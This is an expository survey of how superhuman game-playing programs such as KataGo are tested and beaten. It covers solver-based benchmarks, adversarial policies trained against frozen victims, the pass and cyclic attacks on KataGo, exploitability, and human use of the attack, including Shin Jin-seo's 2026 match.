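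Full-size Go has not been solved, but some of its endgames can be. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses endgames in which walls of safe stones split the board into small areas, which a solver can analyse separately and then combine. In each of the 22 original problems, White is to move and can win by half a point. A strong KataGo network found a winning move in 58% of them without search and 74% with 100 visits. In one problem, it rated every move below 0.4, including the only winning move, during a search of more than 200,000 visits. Problems decided by half a point are hard for strong humans too, and few amateurs would have spotted these errors, so the results measure the network's distance from perfect play.

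All of these counts concern moves, but a program can choose the right move even when its value estimates are poor. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) measures value error and regret separately in Connect Four and 7×7 Hex. Value error is the average gap between the network's value and the true one. Regret is the average true value lost by playing the program's move instead of the best one. A network whose values are all too high by 0.1 has a value error of 0.1 and a regret of zero.

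Boige and colleagues compared the usual method, which trains the value head on the results of games, with a simpler one that trains it on the best value one move ahead. The simpler method gave more accurate values in both games, even when the usual one searched 512 visits per move in training. This is surprising because targets built from a maximum become inflated in Q-learning. They hypothesize that in a two-player game, one side's overestimate becomes the other side's underestimate a move earlier, so errors may partly cancel.

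The choice of test positions can greatly change the result. Kong and colleagues found that their basic Connect Four program chose a best move 79% of the time in its own games, but only 59% of the time in 56 positions reached by random moves. The program that had played full games of Chomp perfectly had learned to keep to positions it knew, and it was right in only 29 of 35 random positions.

### Nim

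Nim makes this gap easy to study, because the right answer takes seconds to compute. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move is losing when every column has an even number of 1s and winning otherwise. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the columns for eights, fours, twos and ones contain one, two, one and five 1s, so the player to move can win. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, which makes every count even.

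In *Impartial Games* (2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026), Zhou and Riis trained programs on this game by self-play with tree search. They distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. The value network learned to pick the winner in about 90% of positions with five heaps and a little over 60% with six. With seven, its accuracy was close to chance. Even so, the six-heap program's rating against its own earlier versions rose during training.

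In the position above, the five-heap program's policy head gave 97.4% of its probability to a losing move. The value head correctly rated that move as terrible. But after more than four million visits, the search had tried the winning move only about nine times.

Zhou and Riis blame the odd-or-even rule, since changing a single counter can reverse the answer and seeing all but one heap may reveal nothing about it. In a variant where each player owns separate heaps and the rule does not apply, the same kind of program found the best strategy within ten rounds of training. When they replaced the five-heap network with a lookup table, the policy's accuracy roughly doubled but the values did not improve. The evidence against the value network is therefore weaker than that against the policy.

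Showing the network the previous position as well as the current one may help. According to Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a demonstration page on this research, a network given both can learn how to answer the opponent's last change, while one that sees only the current heaps stays near chance. But Kong and colleagues' Chomp program did no better when they also gave it recent positions. Nim is also an extreme case. Zhou and Riis point out that in Go, part of the board usually gives some information about who is winning.

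### Choosing a test

Symmetry checks are the obvious place to start because they don't require knowing the correct evaluation. Every large violation is a real error, and checking all eight orientations of a Go board takes only eight runs of the network. Adding stones takes far more runs, up to nearly 40 million per game against KataGo at 50 visits, but it finds errors that a person can see and understand. Measuring how often a program is wrong, or confirming that it is right, requires an exact solver, and solvers exist only for small games and special endings.

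All of these tests could miss the error that matters most for KataGo. Wang and colleagues' strongest opponent wins by capturing large ring-shaped groups that KataGo treats as safe. Rotating the board does not reveal the error if the network misjudges the ring in every orientation. An examiner with 800 visits would probably make the same mistake, since the same opponent beats KataGo with 4,096 visits. No solver can solve a crowded board in the middle of a game.

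The recommended-move check has a better chance of finding the error, because KataGo's value estimate has to change sharply at some point before the capture. But the tester would need a game in which such a group forms. These games are presumably rare in self-play, since training would otherwise have corrected the error. The surest way to get one is to train an opponent that steers play toward such a group.

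## Training an opponent against a fixed program

The method for training such an opponent comes from simulated robotics. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked programs that control jointed figures in two-player physical contests. In one, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The programs had learned by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze one program, the victim, and trained a new one, the adversary, solely to beat it. This training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's total, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

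The blocker trained against the fixed runner won 86% of its games, while the blocker that had learned alongside the runner won 47%. The new blocker lay on the ground in a contorted pose and never stood up, and the runner fell over without any contact between them.

A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone didn't explain the falls. Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner by replacing its information about the blocker's position with a constant. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, losing 78% of games, but beat the adversary in 99%. The adversary had been winning because its pose affected the runner's network.

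The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a player who falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less often than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did much worse still when both players had four-legged bodies, which gave it fewer joint positions to vary.

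### Why freezing one player helps

In self-play, both sides keep changing, so a move that works today may fail tomorrow. Once the victim is frozen, its replies follow fixed probabilities and become part of the adversary's environment, like the roll of a die. Let T(s, a, b) be the state that follows when the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action b in state s. The adversary then faces the single-player problem

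T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from the victim's policy π_v(s)

and its rewards change in the same way. In Go, one step of this problem consists of the adversary's move and the victim's reply.

The best solution to this single-player problem, called the best response, is the policy that wins most often against the victim. Any standard reinforcement learning method can search for it. The victim's replies aren't known in advance, so the adversary has to learn by playing against it.

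Freezing the victim also changes which states the training reaches. A self-play program mostly meets opponents much like itself, and may settle into a style of play that similar opponents cannot exploit. Gleave and colleagues started the adversary from a random point, probably outside the range of opponents the victim had learned to handle. The adversary's win rate is a lower bound on what the best response would achieve, so a failed attack does not show that the victim is safe.

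### What the attacker can do

Wang and colleagues took this method to Go. Their threat model, the list of what an attacker is allowed to do, has three parts:

- The adversary places stones and passes like any other player. It cannot add stones to the board or change the victim's input.
- The victim's network stays fixed throughout, as it does when a developer releases a finished model.
- The attacker can run the victim's network on any position and read its outputs, but cannot read its weights, the numbers the network learned in training.

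The third part gives the attacker more access than Gleave and colleagues did, since their adversary saw only the victim's actions. An attacker can get this access to any program they can run on their own machine. Wang and colleagues chose to limit the attacker's access even though KataGo's weights are public.

Under these terms, an attacker could still win by training a better Go program than KataGo, or by searching much further on each move. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues also counted the compute the adversary used in training and play.

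### Learning from games against the victim

The adversary uses KataGo's design and training cycle. The main difference in training is that it plays against the victim, a frozen copy of KataGo, instead of against itself. Wang and colleagues call this victim-play. The training data includes only positions where the adversary is to move, because including the victim's turns would also teach it to imitate KataGo.

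The adversary chooses its moves with 600 visits, and the victim replies at whatever strength the current stage of training sets. Because the adversary's value head learns from the results of these games, its target is

V(s) = the probability that the adversary beats this victim from position s

A position that would be lost against any competent player can have a value near 1 if this victim reliably goes wrong there.

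The adversary's network is much smaller than its target's. It has 6 blocks of layers with 96 channels each, while the 2022 network has 40 blocks with 256 channels each. Evaluating a position with it takes about a fiftieth of the computation.

### A search that expects the victim's mistakes

Ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent will choose the worst reply for the searcher. An adversary that searched this way would avoid any trap with a known escape, even if the victim never finds it. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search and called the result adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS).

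When the walk down the tree reaches a position x where the victim is to move, the search draws the next move at random from the victim's own policy:

next move ~ π_v(x)

When the adversary is to move, the search takes the move with the highest score, as KataGo does:

score(c) = Q′(c) + α · P(c) · √(N′(x) − 1) / (1 + N′(c))

P(c) is the probability from the adversary's policy head, and α again sets how much the search explores. N′ counts only finished games and positions where the adversary is to move, presumably because the adversary's network has never trained on positions where the victim is to move. Q′ is the average value over the positions that N′ counts. N′ also replaces N in the final choice of move.

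Suppose the adversary can set a trap with move A. The victim's policy head gives 90% to a careless reply, after which the adversary wins with probability 0.95, and 10% to the reply that refutes the trap, after which it wins with probability 0.05. An ordinary search sends more and more of its visits to the refutation, so its value for A falls towards 0.05. The adversarial search samples the replies in the victim's own proportions, so its value for A approaches

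0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

If a sound alternative, move B, is worth 0.10, the ordinary search eventually prefers B and the adversarial search plays A.

The 0.86 is right only if the victim picks its moves directly from its policy head. A victim that looks ahead may always find the refutation, and then A is a blunder worth only 0.05. Wang and colleagues describe four ways to predict the victim's move that handle this problem differently.

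| Version | Where the predicted move comes from | Cost of each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling (A-MCTS-S) | The victim's policy head | One network run |
| Symmetry-averaged (A-MCTS-S++) | The policy head, averaged over rotated and reflected boards | Up to eight runs |
| Recursive (A-MCTS-R) | A new tree search with the victim's settings | As many runs as the victim has visits |
| Victim model (A-MCTS-VM) | A copy of the victim's network, trained further to predict its moves | One run, plus the extra training |

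The symmetry-averaged version copies a detail of KataGo's play. When KataGo moves without search, and at the root of any search, it evaluates the board in several of its eight orientations and averages the policies:

π_root(x) = (1/|S|) · Σ g⁻¹(π(g(x)))

The sum runs over a random set S of orientations. Each g rotates or reflects the board, and g⁻¹ maps the resulting move probabilities back to the original orientation.

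The recursive version predicts a searching victim's moves as accurately as possible, but the victim's search is partly random, so the victim may still choose a different move. This version also takes a great deal of computation. An adversary with 600 visits facing a victim with 4,096 would need up to about 2.5 million network runs per move.

The victim model is only a proposal. It would take as little compute to run as sampling, and it might predict the victim better because it would learn from the strange positions that the adversary creates. But copying the victim's network requires its weights, which the adversary can't access under the threat model. Training a new network to imitate the victim wouldn't require the weights, but Wang and colleagues expect it to need a very large number of games.

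### Is a better model of the victim worth the cost?

The recursive version helped most when the adversary had trained only against victims that did not search. Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 15% of games with sampling and 88% with recursion against the 2022 network at 8 visits. The recursive version's win rate fell to 8% when the network used 16 visits.

Recursion mattered less once the adversary had trained against victims that search. An earlier version of their second adversary, trained on victims with up to 256 visits, won all its test games with recursion and did worse with symmetry averaging. The final version did so well with plain sampling that recursion added nothing in tests against victims with up to 128 visits, and symmetry averaging didn't help either. The adversary can apparently learn to set traps that work on a searching victim even when its own search models the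 victim as never looking ahead.

Simulating only part of the victim's search may be a good compromise. A Go expert on the team found five games in which the adversary had trapped a victim using a million visits but then let it escape. When the adversary simulated 10 of the victim's visits, it found the winning move in two of these positions. With 100 simulated visits it succeeded in three, and with 100,000 in all five. Simulating 100 visits takes about 60,000 network runs per move, far fewer than the victim itself uses. The expert chose these positions because the search that used less compute had failed in them, so they don't show how much simulating the victim's search would raise the overall win rate.

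Against a victim with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits. More search did not help and may have hurt. Searching further ahead helps little when the search models the victim wrongly at every step.

### Random weights and a curriculum

The adversary's network starts with random weights because the threat model doesn't allow copying the victim's weights. A random start also encourages the adversary to explore instead of becoming another ordinary Go player. The starting point can affect which weakness the training finds. When Wang and colleagues started one adversary from an early KataGo network, it learned an attack that beat a modified KataGo but lost to the original.

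A random network loses almost every game to KataGo, and if every game has the same result, the value head learns very little from it. The network also has a head that predicts the final owner of each point. Ownership varies between games even when the winner does not, so the network can still learn something about Go from its losses.

The adversary also trains against a series of increasingly strong victims, called a curriculum. These victims are checkpoints, networks that KataGo's developers have published from throughout its training. For the first attack, Wang and colleagues used six checkpoints playing without search, from one about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training to the 2022 network. The adversary moved on to the next victim once it was winning more than half its games against the current one.

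The second attack trained its adversary in 28 stages. The adversary first played a very early checkpoint, whose network was as small as the adversary's own, and took eleven stages to reach the 2022 network without search. From there, the victim's search visits rose from 2 to 131,072, mostly by doubling, and the win rate needed to advance rose from 50% to 75%.

The adversary's style changed a great deal during training. An expert on the team reviewed a sample of its games from each tenth of the run. At first it won by captures that followed no pattern the expert could identify. After about 220 million training steps, it beat the 2022 network, which was playing without search, by luring it into building a large group with few liberties. The adversary scattered single stones around this group, and the victim could have captured these stones at once. The victim often lost by filling one of its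 own last two liberties to connect two groups. This attack failed almost completely against a victim that searched with 4,096 visits, probably because the capture came so soon after the mistake that the search could find it.

By about 270 million steps, the adversary was mostly attacking ring-shaped groups, but it still struggled against victims that used search until nearly 500 million. Successful attacks on the 4,096-visit victim needed at least three moves between the decisive mistake and the capture, and the adversary began to produce positions with this delay regularly late in training. By 498 million steps it had faced victims with at most 256 visits, and over the last 47 million steps the maximum rose to 131,072. Increasing the victims' search during the curriculum appears to have favoured traps with a longer delay.

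### How close this comes to the best response

Nobody can compute the best response to a Go program, so the method needs checking in games where the best response is known. Timbers, Bard and colleagues did this for a closely related method in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). They released a first version in 2020, and Wang and colleagues describe the work as concurrent with their own.

Their algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, also handles games with hidden information, such as poker. Each round of its search starts by sampling the hidden part of the state, such as the opponent's cards. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hand, given the opponent's known policy and the moves so far. The rest of the round works like KataGo's search, except that it uses the opponent's policy on the opponent's turns.

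The training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ p*(m) · log p(m) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's predicted value. For each move m, p*(m) is the share of the search spent on m, and p(m) is the probability the policy head gives it. The last term keeps the weights small. Go has no hidden information, so the search has no cards to sample and the method is very close to A-MCTS-S.

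Against opponents that moved at random, the trained players usually achieved at least 95% of what an exact best response would win, but only about 90% in two-player limit Texas hold'em. Timbers and colleagues also tried stronger opponents in seven small games of bidding or pursuit. They built these opponents by approximating perfect play and deliberately stopping early, so that some weakness remained. Against them, the trained players achieved between 94.9% and 99.9% of what an exact best response would win.

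The course of training matters as well as the final score. In Leduc poker, which is played with six cards, a player that always folds and a fairly sophisticated one had almost the same exploitability (1 and 1.01), but the training curves showed that the sophisticated player was harder to exploit.

Timbers and colleagues then attacked two copies of AlphaZero, DeepMind's general game-playing program, that had trained on Go. Both used 800 rounds of search per move. One had learned its values from the final results of games, and the other from its own estimates 25 steps later. The copy that learned from its own estimates won about 77% of the games between the two, but it lost about 40% of its games to an adversary, compared with about 20% for the copy that learned from final results.

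The programs were far more vulnerable than these figures suggest. Timbers and colleagues next used a curriculum that raised the victim's search from 1 round to 800 in seven stages, and reported win rates of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same training curves as showing 90% without search and 65% with 800 rounds. By either estimate, the first attack missed most of the weakness, so the gap between 20% and 40% may partly reflect how hard each program was to attack with that method. The method's accuracy in small games does not guarantee that it finds the worst weakness in Go.

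Wang and colleagues estimate that these victims played between the level of a top-300 professional and slightly above the best humans. KataGo with thousands of visits is clearly superhuman, so it was a harder test.

### The pass attack

The first adversary in Wang and colleagues' 2023 paper won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 network playing without search. It trained for about 92,000 games and used 20.4 GPU-days of compute, about 0.13% of what was used to train the victim.

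The adversary wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo builds a much larger area. Human players would award KataGo the game, but under the modified Tromp-Taylor rules the scattered stones stay on the board and KataGo doesn't score the empty points around them. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too and wins on points.

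In a separate sample of 250 games, the 2022 network passed and lost in 247, and won the other three without passing. Both its policy head and its value head were wrong. After its last move, the value head always put the network's chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86. The adversary's value head estimated a 98.6% chance of winning, close to the actual rate of 98.8%, so a small network can evidently learn to judge these positions if it trains on them.

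Some observers suggested that KataGo was simply playing by human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the features that make it do so. The rules used in these games were also the ones KataGo had trained on most, although its developer estimated that they made up only a few percent of the training data, or up to 20% counting minor variations.

Simpler attacks exposed some of the same weakness. A program that played random moves as near the edge as possible won 45% of games when the 2022 network played Black without search, usually because of the komi. The checkpoint from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to a program that moved entirely at random. None of these simple attacks worked well once the 2022 network had 4 visits, and the trained adversary could not exploit it at 32 or more visits. Search probably helps because when it tries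 a pass followed by the adversary's pass, the game ends and it can use the real score instead of an estimate.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The first adversary lost every game against the patched program. They trained a second adversary against it, again from random weights. This adversary learned the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to form a large group that loops around and connects to itself, then surrounds and captures that group.

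| Search by the 2022 network | Adversary's wins with the patch | Adversary's wins without the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,048 games | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% of 1,052 games | 97.3% of 1,000 games |

The results without the patch matter because the patch, a rule against passing, could itself have caused the victim's losses. The adversary used 600 visits throughout, and its search assumed that the victim made no visits.

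This attack took far more compute than the first. Training used about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the victim's compute, though the true share may be lower because the estimate for the victim is a minimum. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of the number used to train the 2022 network, but the later games took a lot of compute because the victim searched so much. After 750 GPU-days, the adversary won 65% of games against the patched victim with 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 it won 94%. The final thousand GPU-days raised the win rate by less than two percentage points at that level of search.

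The adversary wins and loses by large margins. In ten games against the patched victim with 4,096 visits, published on FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, it wins eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and loses two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to set up the capture, so it has almost nothing left if the capture fails. The adversary trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19, but it forms rings and wins only on those of at least 12×12.

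### One game, move by move

Wang and colleagues analyse a game in which the adversary, playing White, beats the patched 2022 network with 1,600 visits. The adversary opens poorly. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in KataGo's position would also have a large advantage.

At move 20, White starts a small group in the top left that any experienced player would judge dead. Elsewhere it plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to KataGo, playing Black. The expert who annotated the game suspects this helps White later. KataGo is so strong in the centre that it can leave many nearby moves unanswered.

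Black's stones gradually close around the small white group. At move 74, White begins to use this apparently dead group in a larger plan, and over more than a hundred moves White surrounds the black stones from outside. The black stones now form a ring with white stones inside and around it. The ring is not connected to Black's other groups, so it will die unless Black breaks out or captures some of the surrounding stones.

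Until White plays move 189, Black could save the ring with a straightforward move and keep a huge lead. The annotator thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might find it, but KataGo, playing Black, moves elsewhere. After move 189 the ring cannot escape, and Black has no way to recover in the 109 moves that follow. In games like this one, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

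The same expert examined ten games that the adversary lost. In every one, the adversary had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn with correct play, but it let the victim escape. Some of these errors came from using a model of the victim that takes little compute. The adversary's search assumed that KataGo would not defend, so it did not prioritize the capture. The recursive search found the right move in such cases. In the other six games, KataGo broke out of the encirclement before the adversary had a clear chance to capture. KataGo may have been responding to the danger, but players also make moves like these to finish off a game that is already won.

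## Telling an exploit from stronger play

A program that wins 97% of its games against KataGo may have found a blind spot, or it may simply play better Go. To tell which, researchers can check whether the program also beats players weaker than KataGo, how much compute it used, and whether cruder opponents win as often. They also have to rule out wins that depend on an unusual way of counting the score. If the same strategy beats other programs, or works when humans play it, that is further evidence of a real weakness.

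### Best response and exploitability

Write u(π, π_v) for the average result of a player with strategy π against a fixed victim with strategy π_v, and u* for the result when both sides play perfectly. The best response is the strategy with the highest u(π, π_v), and

exploitability(π_v) = max over π of u(π, π_v) − u*

In rock-paper-scissors, a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. Perfect players choose each move a third of the time, so u* is 0. Suppose the victim instead plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

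| Opponent always plays | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The best response is to play paper every time, so the victim's exploitability is 0.25. An opponent who has only partly learned the victim's habits might play paper 60% of the time and rock 40%, for an average of 0.15. A tester who sees only this opponent can conclude that the exploitability is at least 0.15. A trained adversary's average is also a lower bound, because exploitability is the highest average that any possible strategy can achieve, including strategies that training failed to find.

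If a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, then u* is 0.5, because one colour always wins under perfect play and each player wins half the games. The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games against the 2022 network with 4,096 visits, so that program's exploitability is at least 0.473, out of a possible 0.5. A failed attack can leave this lower bound far below the true exploitability, as the pass adversary's did against the patched KataGo.

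Even very high exploitability does not prove that a program has a blind spot. If a program always makes the same move in the same position and always plays the same colour, then either no opponent can beat it or some sequence of moves beats it every time. Nobody knows how to play full-size Go perfectly, so almost every such program must have a losing sequence. A perfect player would find one, and that would count as stronger play rather than a trick.

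### A cycle of wins

Results against other players show whether an adversary is exploiting its victim or playing better. Wang and colleagues look for non-transitivity, a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the adversary. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an adversary who always plays paper beats the victim, the victim beats a player who always plays scissors, and that player beats the adversary.

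The cyclic adversary plays like a beginner. Wang and colleagues let the public play it on the KGS server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu. Kyu ranks count down towards 1 as players improve, and GnuGo, a much older program without a neural network, ranks 10 or 11 kyu on the same server. If strength were transitive, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against the 2022 network would put it about 620 Elo points ahead. That network already rates about 4,500 with 512 rounds of search, so the adversary would rate above 5,100.

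Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, also played both adversaries. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games.

The adversary's search predicted that its human opponents would play like KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a more accurate model of them would have helped much, because the adversaries often do badly even against other versions of KataGo. A stronger player should find weaker versions easier to beat. But the pass adversary, which almost always beat the 2022 network without search, won only about 22% of games against a checkpoint from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, though that checkpoint loses even to random moves. The cyclic adversary did well against the same checkpoint but poorly against a far earlier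 one.

Elo ratings place all players on a single line, so they cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) compared game programs using methods that allow for cycles. One of them, AlphaRank, models a population that tends to switch to strategies that beat its current one, and scores each strategy by the share of time the population spends on it. In a pure cycle of three, each strategy scores a third. Li and colleagues also replaced their training opponents as their programs improved, because a program that trains against a fixed opponent may overfit to that opponent's flaws, which is what a tester wants when training an adversary.

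### Compute and simple opponents

An adversary trained with little compute probably didn't win by being the stronger player. The pass adversary trained for only 20.4 GPU-days, about 4% of the 513 GPU-days that KataGo's original run took to overtake ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. That much training is very unlikely to have produced a stronger program than the 2022 network.

The case is weaker for the cyclic adversary. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, which is 14% of what the 2022 network used but more than four times what the original run used. That is enough to train a very strong Go program, so the amount of compute does not rule out better play.

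Compute used during the game is better evidence. The adversary makes 600 visits with a small network and runs KataGo's network about once per visit to predict replies. In total, this takes about 15% of the computation that KataGo uses with 4,096 visits. Even so, someone might find a way to train a much better program with little compute. Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call such a program an attack, so they also look for non-transitivity.

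Comparing the adversary with hard-coded opponents helps show whether it has learned anything specific. If random moves beat the victim as often as the adversary does, the victim may fail against anything unfamiliar. Besides the random and edge-playing programs, Wang and colleagues wrote Spiral, which fills the board from the edge in counterclockwise order, and Mirror, which reflects the opponent's last move across a diagonal.

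All four baselines also pass if the victim has just passed and a second pass would win. The edge-playing program did best against the 2022 network without search, but the baselines relied on the komi and almost never won as Black. The pass adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points. No baseline did well against the network patched against early passing, even when that network played without search, though Mirror won very occasionally. The cyclic adversary won every game under the same conditions. Crude, unfamiliar play therefore explains part of the pass attack's success, but almost none of the cyclic attack's.

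### Do the rules decide the winner?

The pass attack wins under KataGo's usual training rules but not under human scoring, even though KataGo's human-style features were off in these games. Whether such a win is evidence of a blind spot depends on what the value network is for. If it is meant to predict the winner under the rules it receives, an estimate above 99.5% just before a loss is a serious error. But the error is about when to stop playing, and doesn't show that KataGo misjudges which groups can survive. It matters little to someone who uses KataGo to study human games. The pass adversary's losses to the patched program confirm that its wins depended entirely on early passes.

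The cyclic attack avoids this dispute. The adversary fills the last liberty of a large group and removes the stones from the board, as players do under any rules of Go, so those stones would stay captured under human scoring.

The patch created a weakness of its own. In a position called a seki, opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. In one example with 128 visits, the original 2022 network passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version has to play into the seki and loses by 25.5. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary, starting from an early KataGo network, that beat the patched version by setting up such positions. Its attack depends on the patch, unlike the cyclic attack, so it lost to the original program.

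### The same attack on other programs

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary, without retraining it, against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits and ELF OpenGo with 80,000. At these settings, both programs usually beat KataGo's 2022 network with 128 visits, which is roughly the number at which that network becomes superhuman. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), even though its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's.

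These rates are low, but a beginner should win none of these games, as Tony Wang points out in the discussion below the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,245, within the world's top 250. Wang adds that the adversary won by using the cyclic attack.

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo may misjudge ring-shaped groups as badly as KataGo does. In the same discussion, KataGo's developer, David Wu, reports that both programs badly misjudged such groups in test positions he tried, as did MiniGo, another independent program. Wu thinks the win rates were low mainly because nobody had trained an adversary against those programs.

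### A human uses the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's game records and then used it without help from a computer. By the blog post's estimate, he plays at about 6-dan amateur strength, well below a professional's. While he sets up and surrounds the ring, he also has to hold enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring wins him the game.

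Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on KGS. In the remaining game he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

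The handicap games are the most convincing evidence of an exploit, because ordinary skill cannot explain a win against a nine-stone handicap. Pelrine let JBXKata005 start with three, five and finally nine extra stones on the board, and still won. Wang and colleagues say that a professional with nine extra stones would have a virtually 100% chance of beating any opponent, human or computer.

Some readers of the blog post objected that the computer deserved the credit, since a costly training run had found the strategy. The post's author compared using it to preparing a chess opening with an engine. For testing the network, it matters more that a person can learn the strategy and adapt it to new games. Some earlier weaknesses of Go programs, by contrast, involved particular sequences, such as the Flying Dagger, a long, complicated corner opening. Developers have since found countermeasures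 to the Flying Dagger.

### How much can a few games show?

Some of these results come from small samples. When the 2022 network used ten million visits per move, the cyclic adversary won 36 of 50 games, or 72%. Wang and colleagues calculate 95% intervals with the Clopper-Pearson method, which looks for the lowest and highest true win rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

P(36 or more wins, if the true rate is 57.5%) = 0.025

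P(36 or fewer wins, if the true rate is 83.8%) = 0.025

The interval therefore runs from 57.5% to 83.8%. It excludes 50%, so the adversary very probably wins more often than it loses. If the two players were evenly matched, the adversary would win 36 or more games in only about one in 770 such samples. But the true rate could easily be ten points above or below 72%.

| Match | Wins | 95% interval |
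|---|---|---|
| Cyclic adversary against KataGo, 4,096 visits | 973 of 1,000 | 96% to 98% |
| Cyclic adversary against KataGo, 10 million visits | 36 of 50 | 58% to 84% |
| Cyclic adversary against Leela Zero | 8 of 132 | 3% to 12% |
| Cyclic adversary against ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 | 1% to 8% |
| Pelrine against JBXKata005 | 14 of 15 | 68% to 99.8% |
| Pelrine against Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | 6 of 9 | 30% to 93% |

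The intervals for Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo overlap so much that the results don't show which program is more vulnerable. Pelrine's record against JBXKata005 is impressive, but fifteen games are too few to establish a win rate above 90%.

These intervals account only for chance, and they assume that the games are independent. If a program repeats the same game, fifty wins may provide no more evidence than one. Selection bias can also inflate a win rate. Wang and colleagues tested each saved version of the cyclic adversary over 50 games, so the best score may be partly due to luck. Luck has much less effect over about a thousand games against each main setting of the victim.

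### Shin Jin-seo's match

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) calls Shin Jin-seo the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had already done so in 2023. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, makes the narrower claim that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and notes that he received a two-stone handicap.

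Shin also had far more time. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game and 30 seconds per move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers chose the handicap and time limits to give both sides roughly equal chances.

Reports disagree about whether 18.5 points was the value of Shin's handicap. 김 (2026), in *신진서, 최강 바둑 AI '카타고'에 2연승…역전 우승*, describes it as komi for KataGo, which would have cancelled most of the handicap. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes it as Shin's lead at the start of the game. The second reading is almost certainly right, because it fits Shin's reported 99% chance of winning and 羊城晚报's separate estimate that two stones are worth about 17 points.

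Shin lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. If he started 18.5 points ahead, KataGo gained about 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third. By that measure, it outplayed him in both games he won. In the cyclic attack, by contrast, KataGo usually builds a large lead and then loses it in a single capture.

Shin tried to protect his lead. After the first game, he told 羊城晚报 (*第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026) that he had hoped to survive if he still led by about 13 points in the middle of the game. In the third game, he stuck to his plan of avoiding fights and securing territory, 观察者网 reports. A player using the cyclic attack does nearly the opposite, giving up territory to surround a large group.

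Shin opened the second game with the Flying Dagger. According to 羊城晚报, he chose it because the long sequence settles a large part of the board early, which leaves KataGo less room to catch up. That reason does not depend on KataGo making an error in the sequence. KataGo did not collapse afterwards, and Shin said he thought at one point that he was losing.

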